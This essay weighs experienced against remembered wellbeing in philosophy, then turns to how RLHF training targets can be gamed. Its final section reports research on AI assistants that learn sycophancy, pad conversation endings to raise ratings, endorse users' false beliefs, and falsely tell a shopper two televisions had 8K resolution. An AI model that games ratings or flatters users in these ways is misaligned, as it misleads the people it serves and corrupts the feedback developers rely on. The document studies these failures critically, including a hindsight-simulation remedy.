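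If people overweight endings so much that adding bad years makes them rate a life higher, the same habit could explain why they prefer Velleman's improving life. That is a good reason to distrust the preference where the endings differ. But it doesn't explain the preference for the election over the lottery, because the politician ends up equally well off in both cases, and the two marriages also end equally happily. The James Dean effect therefore casts more doubt on giving later goods extra weight than on the claim that relations between events matter.

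People's ratings of lives depend on more than how the final years felt. Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, note that most research on end effects had varied how pleasant the ending was instead of what it meant. They argue that events after someone's death shift ratings much as endings do. The dead can't enjoy such events, so Feldman's suggestion about extra enjoyment doesn't explain this result. But the result is doubtful support for narrative value, because a posthumous event can't change how happy someone was while alive. If it also changes how happy raters think the person was, their view of the story is probably influencing their view of the person's feelings.

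### People who don't live by a story

Another objection is that many people don't think of their lives as stories. In *Against Narrativity*, Strawson (2004) rejects two claims that others often accept together. The psychological narrativity thesis is that human beings ordinarily experience their lives as a narrative. The ethical narrativity thesis is that doing so is good, and essential to living well or to being fully a person. Strawson writes that "there are deeply non-Narrative people" and that some good ways to live are not narrative at all (quoted in Mind Hacks, *Against narrativity*, 2010).

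Strawson describes an "Episodic" person, who doesn't think of their present self as something that existed in the further past or will exist in the further future. Hyvärinen, in *'Against Narrativity' Reconsidered*, says he has no trouble identifying with this person. Lukić (2024) argues that exceptions to the narrative account of the self are very few, and that Strawson limits that account without offering a valid alternative. But even a few exceptions would count against the claim that everyone needs a narrative outlook to live well.

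Kauppinen accepts that people without such an outlook can live perfectly good lives, and thinks their lives can still have high narrative value. A teacher who never reflects on her past may still teach better because of what she learned as a nurse. It is less clear why this connection should be good for her in itself if she doesn't care about it. Velleman requires only that a creature be able to care about its life as a whole, which he thinks people can do and cows can't. Someone who believes that a person's welfare must depend on her own standards will find this requirement too weak.

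Berg (2023), in *Do good lives make good stories?*, objects to the importance narrativists give to connected lives. In one of her examples, Andy starts as a dock worker, rises to lead the national union and helps get a workers' rights bill passed. Crystal wants to try everything once, and moves happily between jobs, hobbies and relationships. Berg thinks Crystal's life can be just as good for her as Andy's is for him, and that a narrativist has to deny this.

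In *Better Life Stories Make Better Lives*, Kauppinen replies that Andy and Crystal differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test the value of connection. He also thinks the best lives contain several different projects that support one another, rather than one lifelong theme. This makes narrativism more plausible, but Berg doubts that the softened version tells us much about living well that other theories don't. Crystal's case is at least a good reason not to treat connection as the main thing that makes a life go well.

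### What happened and what someone remembers

Kauppinen distinguishes two claims about life stories. The first is that people benefit from making their lives coherent by recounting them to themselves and others. Rosati and Helena de Bres have defended something like it, though both stress other benefits of storytelling, such as a sense of self-worth or understanding. The second, which Kauppinen and Velleman hold, is that the value lies in how the events of a life actually bear on one another. A person can be wrong about that, just as she can be wrong about how long a pain lasted.

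Suppose that five years after her breakup the woman is happily married. She tells friends that the breakup taught her to say what she wants, and that her marriage works because of it. If this is true, the painful months have narrative value because they contributed to something valuable. But the story may be false. She may be no more forthright than before, and her husband may simply be easier to live with. Her remembering self could be just as content with the false story, but on Kauppinen's view the months would have no narrative value, because they led to nothing valuable. The same would be true if an assistant had helped her write the story.

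She could also make the opposite mistake. She may have learned during those months to say what she wants, but have forgotten when she learned it, and now think of them as a waste. Then they have narrative value even though she remembers them as worthless. An accurate account could correct her memory in either case, but it couldn't change whether the breakup had helped her.

Velleman blurs this point when he describes the marriages, because he mentions that one person regards the bad years as a dead loss and the other as a foundation. Kauppinen adds the assumption that both are correct. Without that assumption, people could redeem any misfortune just by changing their minds about it. Kauppinen grants that a comforting false story can still make someone feel better, but that benefits the experiencing self.

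Sumner requires that people be informed, so he would not treat a person's judgment of her life as authoritative if it rested on the false story. This would remove much of the disagreement between the narrative and life-satisfaction views. The two views would still differ about someone who knew that the breakup had helped her and didn't care. Sumner would let her judge whether that made her life any better, while on Kauppinen's view it did.

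Narrative value also doesn't cancel what the experiencing self went through. Velleman thinks people have an interest in how they are faring at each moment and another in how their lives go as a whole, and that neither reduces to the other. Because people necessarily live from moment to moment, their interest in the whole life doesn't automatically override their interest in the moment. Even if the woman's distress at one in the morning later teaches her something, it was still bad for her that night.

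The philosopher Ben Bradley objects that giving weight both to a person's whole life and to their future can leave no single answer about what is in their interest. Kauppinen illustrates the problem with a man who could have a better future by leaving a long marriage, but a better life as a whole by staying in it. Kauppinen's solution lets people decide, within limits, how much weight to give each. Those who are psychologically closer to their past selves must give more weight to their lives as a whole.

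## Whether hindsight has authority over the present

The student may one day be glad that he worked out the algebra himself. Someone who expects this could argue for making him do it tonight because he will be glad afterwards. Parents, teachers and doctors often use this argument, and an assistant could use it to justify withholding an answer. The argument assumes that a person's later judgement has some authority over what they want now.

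### Pain and pleasure that nobody will remember

Kahneman tests how much hindsight matters to people by asking what holiday they would choose if a drug would make them forget it afterwards. In *The remembering self vs the experiencing self*, Pollock (2012) first considered an ordinary holiday and thought of hiking the East Coast Trail in Newfoundland, because he wanted a challenge. People often value having done a hard hike, so someone who will forget it has a reason to choose a beach instead. One commenter in the *TED Talks* thread compared the question to choosing a holiday for another person who will die when it ends.

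Kahneman thinks people take holidays largely for the sake of the remembering self. A second week as good as the first doubles the pleasure of a holiday but barely improves the memory, because it adds nothing new to the story. He asks whether people would choose the same holiday if they knew a drug would erase their memory of it afterwards. But the drug would also remove the pleasure of recalling the trip and talking about it, so even someone who cared only about experience might change their plans.

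In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman also imagines a painful operation in which the patient stays conscious and is then given a drug that erases the memory. He found most people surprisingly indifferent to the pain they would forget. *The Unreliable Narrator*, a blog post about the book, quotes his remark that his experiencing self "is like a stranger to me".

Shortform's *Remembering Self*, a summary of the book, offers the patient either a general anaesthetic followed by a month of mild pain, or an intensely painful operation that is then forgotten. It reports that many people prefer the second option and takes this as indifference to the experiencing self. But suppose the operation lasts an hour and its pain rates −10 per hour, while the mild pain rates −1 per hour for 16 waking hours a day over 30 days. The totals are −10 for the operation and −480 for the month, so someone trying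 to minimise total pain would also choose the painful operation.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a drug that gives a cleaner test of whether only remembered utility matters. According to AskPhilosophers (2011), a website where philosophers answer readers' questions, the drug lets patients feel pain, paralyses them so that they show no sign of it, and leaves them with amnesia. If only remembered utility mattered, a hospital could replace its anaesthetics with this drug without making its patients worse off, which is very hard to believe.

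### Parfit's operations

Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, imagines waking up in hospital with no memory of the past few hours. Surgeons perform a safe but very painful operation without anaesthetic and afterwards give patients a drug that makes them forget it. A nurse tells him that either he suffered ten hours of pain yesterday in the longest operation ever performed, or he will suffer one hour of pain later today in a short one. Parfit would be greatly relieved to learn that he had already suffered for ten hours, and he thinks most people would share his preference.

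If forgotten pain didn't matter, the patient would have no reason to prefer either answer, since he will remember neither operation. His relief is therefore evidence against the view that only remembered utility counts. But it doesn't support total utility either, because someone who wanted his life to contain as little pain as possible would hope that the one-hour operation was still to come.

A life-satisfaction theorist would ask whether the pain changes the patient's informed judgement of his life. A single forgotten operation might not change that judgement, whether it lasted one hour or ten. On Velleman's view, pain that leads to nothing may have little effect on the value of the life as a whole, but it is still bad for the patient while it lasts. Neither view explains why it should matter so much that the pain is over.

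Parfit includes the amnesia to make the comparison fair. A patient who is about to suffer knows that the pain is coming and can imagine it, but he can't remember it. With the drug, a patient who has already suffered is in the same position. Parfit denies that forgetting pain later removes the reason to be concerned about it beforehand. If it did, someone who knew he was about to die would have no reason to be troubled on learning that his death would be painful, because he would never remember the pain.

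In a second version without amnesia, the patient remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. Either he suffered for five hours and it is over, or he suffered for two hours and has one more to come. Parfit still hopes for the five hours, an attitude he calls the bias towards the future. This bias goes beyond a sensible focus on what people can change, because even people who know that torture is inevitable are relieved when it is over.

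The bias affects judgements made in hindsight even when memory is accurate. Parfit writes that he can recall three days of severe pain in 1979 without any distress. He also imagines learning that he has just been through a month of agony that doctors made him forget. He would regret the wasted month but be indifferent to the agony, whereas he would be extremely distressed to learn that such a month was about to begin. As he observes, people's calm about past suffering doesn't show that it wasn't bad.

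Parfit adds that the bias doesn't apply to events that make people proud or ashamed. This matters to justifying the algebra lesson by what the student will say later. When he looks back, the half hour of frustration may no longer bother him, but he may still be proud of having solved the problem. He will probably call the lesson worthwhile even if he remembers exactly how frustrating it was. Before the lesson, he is biased against it because all the frustration is still ahead of him.

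It is uncertain how widely people share Parfit's reaction. *Why are people so darn past biased?* describes an experiment in which far more people had the opposite bias than the researchers expected. The researchers think the explanation for this weakens any general conclusion drawn from Parfit's operations. But the argument against remembered utility doesn't depend on everyone sharing his preference, because anyone who cares which patient they are is treating forgotten pain as important.

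### Harman's analysis of later gladness

Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with an everyday case. She is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, realises that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and concludes that she should work. By "glad" she means preferring what happened to the alternative, which need not involve feeling happy. The reasoning seems sound, and it has roughly these steps:

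1. If I make this choice, I will later prefer to have made it, and that preference will be reasonable.
2. If I can expect to have a reasonable preference later, when I will be no worse placed to judge, I should have that preference now.
3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
4. So I should make it.

The first step already excludes some cases. A drug might make someone happy with terrible decisions, or misleading evidence might convince an explorer that an expensive expedition had succeeded. Nobody thinks such gladness is a reason to take the drug or go on the expedition.

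Harman then describes cases in which the later preference is reasonable but the conclusion still seems wrong. A teenager who has a child now will love that child and be glad she didn't wait, but it doesn't follow that she should have a child now. If the parents of a deaf baby decide against a cochlear implant, which would enable him to understand speech, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult. They will love the person he has become and be glad they didn't make him someone very different.

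Harman thinks the mistake is in the second step. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change between now and later. But what we can reasonably prefer can change, because the people we love change. The parents may admit that their son's life would have gone better with the implant and still reasonably not wish for a different son. When he was a baby, they didn't yet love the adult he would become, so they didn't have that reason for their preference.

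The same parents would probably also be glad if they had chosen the implant. The argument can therefore be used to support both options, which shows something is wrong with it. Harman doesn't think this fully explains the flaw, because it might mean only that either choice is reasonable, and she thinks it would be unreasonable for the teenager to have a child now.

Comparing how glad someone would be after each choice doesn't solve the problem. Harman describes Mary, who has four children, is only just coping, and knows that a fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off. If she has the fifth child, she will be intensely glad because she will love the child. If she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad to have been sensible. Her stronger gladness in the first case reflects love and doesn't show that having another child would be the better decision.

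In another of Harman's cases, which doesn't involve a child, an easygoing person who likes to challenge authority considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. Service would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and she would come to value those changes. Harman thinks her later approval is no reason to join, although the argument that it is one sounds better here than when a child is involved. This case is the closest to education, which can also change what people value.

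Harman still accepts the reasoning about the paper. Working on it is the better choice, which explains both why she should do it and why she will be glad she did. Later gladness is usually evidence that a choice was better. It doesn't count as evidence if it is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or arises from attachment to someone or from the person's inability to identify with who they would otherwise have become. On her view, predicting gladness can help someone discover what they should do, but it doesn't make the choice right.

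The woman's breakup shows how attachment can mislead. Suppose an assistant gives her bad advice that night, and the advice starts a chain of events that leads her to the man she marries. Five years later she may be glad of everything that led to the marriage, including the advice. Her gladness would be reasonable, but the advice would still have been bad.

### Imposing something on another person

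Harman's cases are mainly about what a person should choose when they will later judge their own choice. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) asks when "you'll be glad I did it" justifies a decision on someone else's behalf. Gerald Dworkin had described parents' restrictions as a wager that their children will eventually see that the restrictions were wise. This explains why piano lessons can be acceptable even when the child dislikes them.

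But a parent can correctly predict that a child will be grateful and still act wrongly. Howard retells a story about an old circus clown whose father broke his legs in childhood to give him a comical walk, and who blessed his father for it. The injury had closed off most other lives, and the clown may have come to value the one that remained because he had no alternative. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. The father can't treat his son's gratitude as permission, because he can't tell it apart from resignation to a bad situation.

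John Rawls took a stricter view. He imagined a psychiatrist who forces a patient to undergo a treatment that changes her philosophical beliefs, and denied that her later endorsement could justify it. Howard thinks Rawls reaches this conclusion too quickly. All values have causes, and the patient might be able to defend her new ones with reasons that don't depend on the treatment. If every value that someone else helped to produce were suspect, pupils could not vouch for their own education.

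Under Howard's proposed test, a decision gains support if the other person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably regret the alternative. The test doesn't settle the cochlear implant case, because the child could reasonably be glad either way. Being glad either way doesn't show that the two choices are equally good, so the parents need other reasons for their choice. Howard also rejects Harman's assumption that being deaf is worse than being hearing.

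Howard also separates being pleased with a result from endorsing the decision that led to it. A father who gambles his child's college fund on slot machines may quadruple it. The child can welcome the money and still think the gamble was wrong. Likewise, a good exam mark could please the student without persuading him that the assistant was entitled to refuse his request.

The two-sided test can support giving the student hints if he would be glad of them after passing the exam and would regret having copied the answers. But Howard sets aside the question of who has the authority to decide for someone else, and an assistant usually has much less of it than a parent does. An adult can also say now whether she accepts the reasons for a choice, so an assistant doesn't have to guess whether she will accept them in a year.

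### Choosing what to become

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people something they could not have known without having them, and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is the chance to become a vampire. No one can know beforehand what it is like. Friends who have become vampires love it, but they judge it by vampire standards. Paul thinks having a child can be similar. If so, people can't make the decision in the usual way, by imagining how each life would feel and choosing the better one. She suggests they can instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

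One reply is that people don't have to rely on imagination. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) denies that pregnancy and parenthood are impossible to imagine beforehand. She argues that even if they were, a woman could choose rationally by relying on what others tell her about their value. She also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because their judgement reflects how glad they are that their children exist. Howard similarly argues that hearing parents can learn from deaf adults what their child is likely to prefer, without knowing what it is like to be deaf.

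Testimony can reduce uncertainty about how a future life will feel, but it doesn't settle whose values should guide the choice. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, holds that a person's future reasons sometimes, but not always, have authority over present decisions. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes, in outline, that people combine the values of their past, present and future selves in a weighted average.

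Suppose the student is considering an advanced mathematics course that would make him care much more about mathematics. He currently rates a life with the course at 2 out of 10 and a life without it at 6. He will later rate his life at 9 if he takes the course and at 7 if he doesn't. If the present and later selves count equally, the course scores 5.5 and skipping it scores 6.5. If the later self has three-quarters of the weight, the course scores 7.25 and skipping it scores 6.75.

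Pettigrew's approach takes a weighted average across selves, so a future self's judgment counts but doesn't always prevail. But the result in this case depends on the weights, and two people could reasonably choose different ones. The average also assumes that a rating of 9 from one self means the same as a 9 from another. A further problem, raised by Harman's example of Mary, is that a choice that produces an exceptionally enthusiastic later self will score well even if the enthusiasm is poor evidence that the choice was wise.

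### When hindsight deserves weight

Hindsight has its best claim to authority when a person has learned something relevant that they didn't know earlier. After the exam, the student knows whether he could solve the problems alone. If he had known this on the night of the lesson, he would have had reason to change his mind, so his later verdict resembles advice from a better-informed friend.

Hindsight is also stronger evidence when the later person judges by standards that the choice didn't produce. The student already wants to pass, and he would still want to if he had copied the answers. If the lesson gave him a new love of algebra, his approval would be weaker evidence, but not worthless, because he might be able to explain algebra's appeal in terms that made some sense to him before, such as being able to check an engineer's calculation himself.

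People learn to live with what they can no longer change, so a favourable judgment in hindsight carries less weight. Rationalization also weakens it. If the woman sent her former partner a cruel message after an assistant encouraged her, she may later insist that he deserved it because admitting otherwise would be painful. Selective memory can also distort her judgment if she forgets most of an unpleasant hour and remembers its gentle ending. She could be sincere in each case.

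Misremembering an experience matters less when the later judgement is about its results. A developer who trains a model on simulated hindsight, which the next section describes, therefore needs to know what that judgement is based on as well as whether it is favourable.

### Prolonging a painful procedure

Doctors face a difficult version of this problem when deciding whether to prolong a colonoscopy so that it ends with milder discomfort. In the randomized trial, patients who had the longer procedure remembered it as less unpleasant and may have been somewhat more likely to return for another. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule*, examines whether doctors should be allowed to do this.

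The case for prolonging a procedure is that a patient with a tolerable memory of it might agree to repeat examinations, which can find cancer early, when treatment works better. The patient might also agree to other unpleasant tests, though Armitage notes that nobody has shown this. Early treatment costs less, which frees resources for other patients, and prolonging procedures could help most in groups with the lowest screening rates. Armitage concludes that the practice appears to satisfy two principles of medical ethics, beneficence (acting for the patient's good) and justice.

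Consent is the main obstacle. Doctors don't have to explain every detail of a procedure, but Armitage argues that they should explain whatever patients are likely to consider significant. Extra discomfort with no immediate clinical benefit probably qualifies. The patients in the trial didn't know about the extra minutes, so the results can't show whether the method would work on people who did. The cold-water experiment is slightly encouraging because the students generally knew which immersion was longer, but nobody had told them that the experimenter was trying to improve their memory of it.

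Doctors who keep quiet about the extra minutes to protect their effect substitute their own judgement for the patient's. Armitage calls this unacceptable paternalism and denies that it is a nudge, a way of steering people that leaves them free to choose otherwise. A patient who doesn't know about the extra minutes can't refuse them. If a doctor told him during those minutes that the examination was still going on, that would also be deception, because the useful part would be over.

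Armitage also considers the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits harm that a person foresees but doesn't intend. He thinks it fails here because the doctor intends the additional pain as a means to a better memory. The doctor could reply that the remaining discomfort is an unwanted side effect, since the mildness of the ending improves the memory and a painless ending would presumably work even better. But the doctrine also requires that the doctor have no less harmful way to achieve the benefit, and Armitage points out that many patients return anyway and that other methods can raise screening rates.

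The benefits are also uneven. If the trial's difference of five percentage points in return rates is real, doctors would have to prolong about 20 examinations to bring back one additional patient. The other 19 would gain a milder memory but no additional screening. Some might consider that a fair exchange for a minute or two of discomfort, but Armitage notes that a doctor can't know what the minutes are worth to a patient without asking.

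Suppose a prolonged examination leads a patient to return, and the second examination finds a cancer early. He learns what happened and says he is glad. His verdict has some authority, because he now knows how the decision affected his health, and he presumably wanted to avoid dying of cancer all along. But if he says only that the examination wasn't so bad, he is reporting the effect the doctor intended, which can't justify the extra minutes. Even if he is glad of the result, he can still object that the doctor didn't ask him before prolonging the examination.

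A doctor could ask beforehand whether the patient would accept a slightly longer examination with a gentler ending, and explain why. If the explanation weakened the effect, some of the health benefit would disappear, but the patient would keep the choice. Better pain relief at the worst moment might avoid the conflict by improving both the experience and the memory. Armitage cites evidence that the peak affects memory more than the end does, though he leaves the ethics of that approach for further work.

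The student's assistant could likewise tell him that the ten easier minutes in lesson B would teach him nothing new but might leave him with a better memory of the evening, and let him decide whether to stop.

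## What happens when each self becomes a training target

A doctor may deliberately prolong an examination to improve the patient's memory of it. A company could train an assistant to behave the same way without intending to, because training strengthens whatever raises the score. If a student gives higher ratings to lessons that end gently, a tutor trained on his ratings may start adding easy minutes that teach him nothing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer therefore has to consider both how well a measure tracks a user's welfare today and how well it would do so after a model had learned to raise the score.

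### What RLHF optimises

In the usual form of RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model, which gives each response a score that predicts these choices. If the scores of responses A and B are r(A) and r(B), the standard formula is:

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent. Developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The smaller the penalty, the harder the training pushes towards high scores.

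People usually make these comparisons soon after reading the responses, but even a quick rating is an evaluation, so RLHF doesn't straightforwardly serve the experiencing self. Suppose hints frustrate the student for 29 minutes, and then he solves the last problem and gives the lesson top marks. Training on his rating would encourage more such lessons, although nearly all of this one felt bad. The rater may also be a paid evaluator with no homework due and no recent breakup, whose approval is neither the experience nor the memory of the user the assistant will later serve.

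### Four possible targets

A developer who wanted to serve one self deliberately could choose among at least four targets.

| Target | Data needed | When the signal arrives | Crediting it to one response | Risk under strong optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling summed over a conversation | Reports or estimates of mood throughout | During the conversation | Easiest, though moods have other causes | Flattery and avoidance of hard truths |
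| Rating at the close | One judgement per conversation | Within minutes | Hard in a long conversation | A managed ending |
| Delayed rating | A second contact with the user | After days or weeks | Harder, because other events intervene | Shaping what the user remembers or wants |
| Periodic judgement of one's life | Repeated surveys of the same people | After months | Almost impossible | Lowering the user's standards |

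Suppose the woman who has just been through a breakup reported her mood after every message. If it fell sharply after the assistant asked about her own part in the quarrel, training would discourage the question and encourage telling her that her partner was entirely to blame. The score, which adds up her mood minute by minute, also depends on how long she stays. An hour at +1 scores 60, while fifteen minutes at +3 scores only 45, so training would reward keeping a contented user talking. It would also reward ending a conversation with a distressed user, because ten more minutes at an average of −3 would subtract 30 points even if they left her calmer.

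A hedonist would also reject this target, because total utility includes how the woman feels over the following days and weeks. Including those feelings would measure her experience more faithfully, but the signal would take weeks to arrive, losing much of the speed that made the target attractive. By then, her job, her friends and her former partner would also have affected the signal.

Few users would report their mood after every message, so a developer might estimate it from the text. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attempt to estimate satisfaction, using data from 90 people who had rated 6,474 assistant responses while planning things like trips and gifts. When an automatic judge knew how each person had rated other conversations, its scores correlated .36 with that person's own. For language-model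 judges without that history, the correlations were between .13 and .21. An assistant trained on such inaccurate estimates could learn to raise them without pleasing users more.

A closing rating is simpler to collect, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can't show which response satisfied or disappointed the user. If the rating follows the peak-end rule, an assistant can raise it by adding ten mild minutes at the end, as in lesson B. The assistant could also save an easy problem and some praise for the end, or leave out the painful comment the student most needed to hear.

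Politeness at the end of a conversation can mislead training too. In an experiment in *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small language model learned each night from simulated users' reactions that day. Some users thanked the model warmly for its effort and left, even though it had failed to help them. In three of five runs, the model learned from one to three of these failures on the first night as if they were successes. Its daily exam scores in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

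When users rate an assistant after a delay, they know more about the consequences, but so much else has happened that the assistant's part in them may be unclear. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives the example of a job application, which can fail for many reasons besides bad advice. Asking users about regret is still practical. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over several sessions, asked participants whether they regretted what they had shared or decided. Neither of its two forms of personalisation detectably changed their answers.

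An assistant can earn a high delayed rating by giving good advice or by changing what the user wants. Suppose the student hopes to become an engineer, and over several months the tutor talks him out of it. In June he may be glad that he copied the answers and kept his evenings free. Harman's cases of later gladness have the same problem, but here training would favour whatever produced the gladness.

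Judgements of a whole life are the hardest to use as a training target. Suppose these ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and one assistant raises the average by 0.05 points more than another. A company would need about 25,000 users in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. A large company could run that comparison, but it couldn't learn from the result which of thousands of responses to encourage. An assistant could also raise the ratings by lowering people's standards, like the tutor who tells the student that some people aren't made for mathematics. It might, for example, keep reminding the woman how many people are lonelier than she is.

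### Approval and accuracy

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) offers some evidence about what users' ratings would encourage. It studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them even when criticism would help more. The study used four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful, the mildly sycophantic version to be supportive and very gentle in disagreement, and the strongly sycophantic version to put agreement ahead of accuracy. The baseline version received no such instructions.

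The versions did about equally well on a test of general knowledge in which nobody argued with them. But when a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with 82 percent of its answers correct, compared with 60 percent for the baseline, 45 percent for the mildly sycophantic version and 9 percent for the strongly sycophantic one.

Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions. One question was whether a four-day working week should become standard. On a five-point scale, the objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. People also found the objective version less respectful than the other three. A company that chose among the four by satisfaction would reject the version that best withstood pressure to give wrong answers.

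The study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and a four-day week is a matter of opinion. Their instructions also changed the model's tone along with its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked its manner. The strongly sycophantic version did no better than the baseline on satisfaction, respect or trust, which suggests that users' appetite for agreement has a limit. (The baseline was already fairly sycophantic.)

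In a second study, 198 people revised their own emails using feedback from one of the four versions. An automatic grader detected no difference in quality between the groups' final emails. Even if approval is a poor guide to accuracy under pressure, then, it may not matter much for a task as simple as revising an email. A harder task, where the user depends more on criticism, would be a better test of the harm.

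### Ratings before and after people act

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automatic classifier to examine 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked when they wrote the paper. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgements with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the three kinds, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, where some users repeatedly asked whether a partner was manipulative and the assistant gave confident verdicts.

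To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 others that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Training directly on these ratings could encourage the assistant to pass judgment on people's partners.

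Some conversations also contained signs that a distortion had actually occurred. The share of thumbs up was still above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they seemed to have adopted a moral judgement or acted against their values. In a related set of about 50 cases from the main sample, people had sent messages that the assistant drafted or coached them on, often to a partner or former partner. Many quickly regretted it, and some wrote "it wasn't me".

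Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations and never asked the same person to rate one conversation twice, so their results do not show that users changed their ratings after acting on the advice. The low ratings are also partly a product of the method. The classifier often recognised a harmful action by the user's expression of regret, so people who acted on bad advice and remained content would have been harder to find.

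The false beliefs are a bigger problem for delayed ratings. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that the assistant had endorsed, then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most still expressed belief in the theories rather than regret. Asking them again a month later would help only if they had discovered the mistake by then. A developer using delayed ratings might therefore learn about the angry message the woman regrets sending, but not about a false account of her partner that she still believes.

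Thumbs ratings are also only one input to training. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, using 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the responses it scored highest did not change the rate of such answers much, so the reward model did little to reinforce or counteract users' apparent preference for them.

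### Simulating hindsight

A developer could wait until users know the results of the advice, but waiting is slow, and some of them would have to suffer the results of bad advice first. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating the results instead. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, works as follows:

1. A real or simulated user talks to the assistant.
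2. The user acts on the conversation, for example by buying a television.
3. A world model, which is a model that predicts what happens next, simulates the outcome. It might report that the television lacks the resolution the user needed.
4. An evaluator sees the outcome and only then judges the conversation.
5. Developers train the assistant on these judgements in the same way as in ordinary RLHF.

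The method relies on a distinction between foresight and hindsight. Liang and colleagues define the user's utility from the end of the conversation (time k) over the next N steps as:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

Here sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is what the user does, θ is the user's preferences, and r measures how good that step is for the user. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later steps count for less. Someone who rates a conversation immediately has to predict U from beliefs the assistant has just influenced, so the assistant can raise the rating by making false promises. In hindsight simulation, the outcome comes from a world model that does not get the conversation as input, so a false promise can't improve the simulated television. This removes the incentive even if the world model makes mistakes, because those mistakes don't depend on what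 the assistant said.

The formula resembles total utility because it sums over time, but it scores each step by the user's preferences, not by how the user feels. It also discounts the future, which Kahneman and colleagues reject. At a discount of 10 percent a day, an exam 60 days away would carry about 0.2 percent of the weight it would have today, so a tutor trained that way would have almost no reason to prepare the student for it.

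In the experiments, "true utility" was a single score for a purchase, with no discounting. It was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Someone who paid $1,800 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $900 would score 0.5.

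The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small and now old models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. They advised simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The assistant could see every feature of the three options, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the outcomes and the evaluator, so even the "human feedback" in the ordinary RLHF condition came from a model.

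In the shopping task, Llama-2-7B trained on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility was −0.71. Training with simulated hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised true utility to +0.18. In one example, the model trained on immediate feedback told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the model trained with hindsight said that none of the options had 8K.

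Those results come from a training algorithm that keeps generating new responses and scoring them. An algorithm that learned from a fixed set of comparisons did less harm when feedback was immediate, with a true utility of −0.51. This fits the worry about strong optimisation, because the method that could search more widely for high ratings served the simulated customers worse.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of Llama-3-8B. Each participant received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted returns as regret.

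| How the model was trained | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

People liked the two models about equally before they knew the outcome. A developer who considered only those early opinions would have seen no reason to choose the model that left far fewer buyers wanting to return their purchase.

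This is good evidence that information about outcomes makes ratings more useful in simple shopping tasks, but it doesn't support the remembering self's way of evaluating. Participants gave their second rating in the same session, so they had little time to forget. The researchers assigned the requirement, so nobody's values changed between the ratings. The study also didn't vary how long a conversation was or how it ended, as a test of duration neglect or the peak-end rule would need to. A hedonist could welcome the results too, because discovering that you have bought the wrong television is unpleasant.

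Hindsight simulation would be much harder to apply to the woman's breakup. A world model can easily check a television's resolution against a table, but to judge advice about an angry message, it would have to predict how her former partner would respond, what she would do next and how she would see it all a year later. It would also have to assume which values she will hold by then. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with several stages may need more adaptive simulation.

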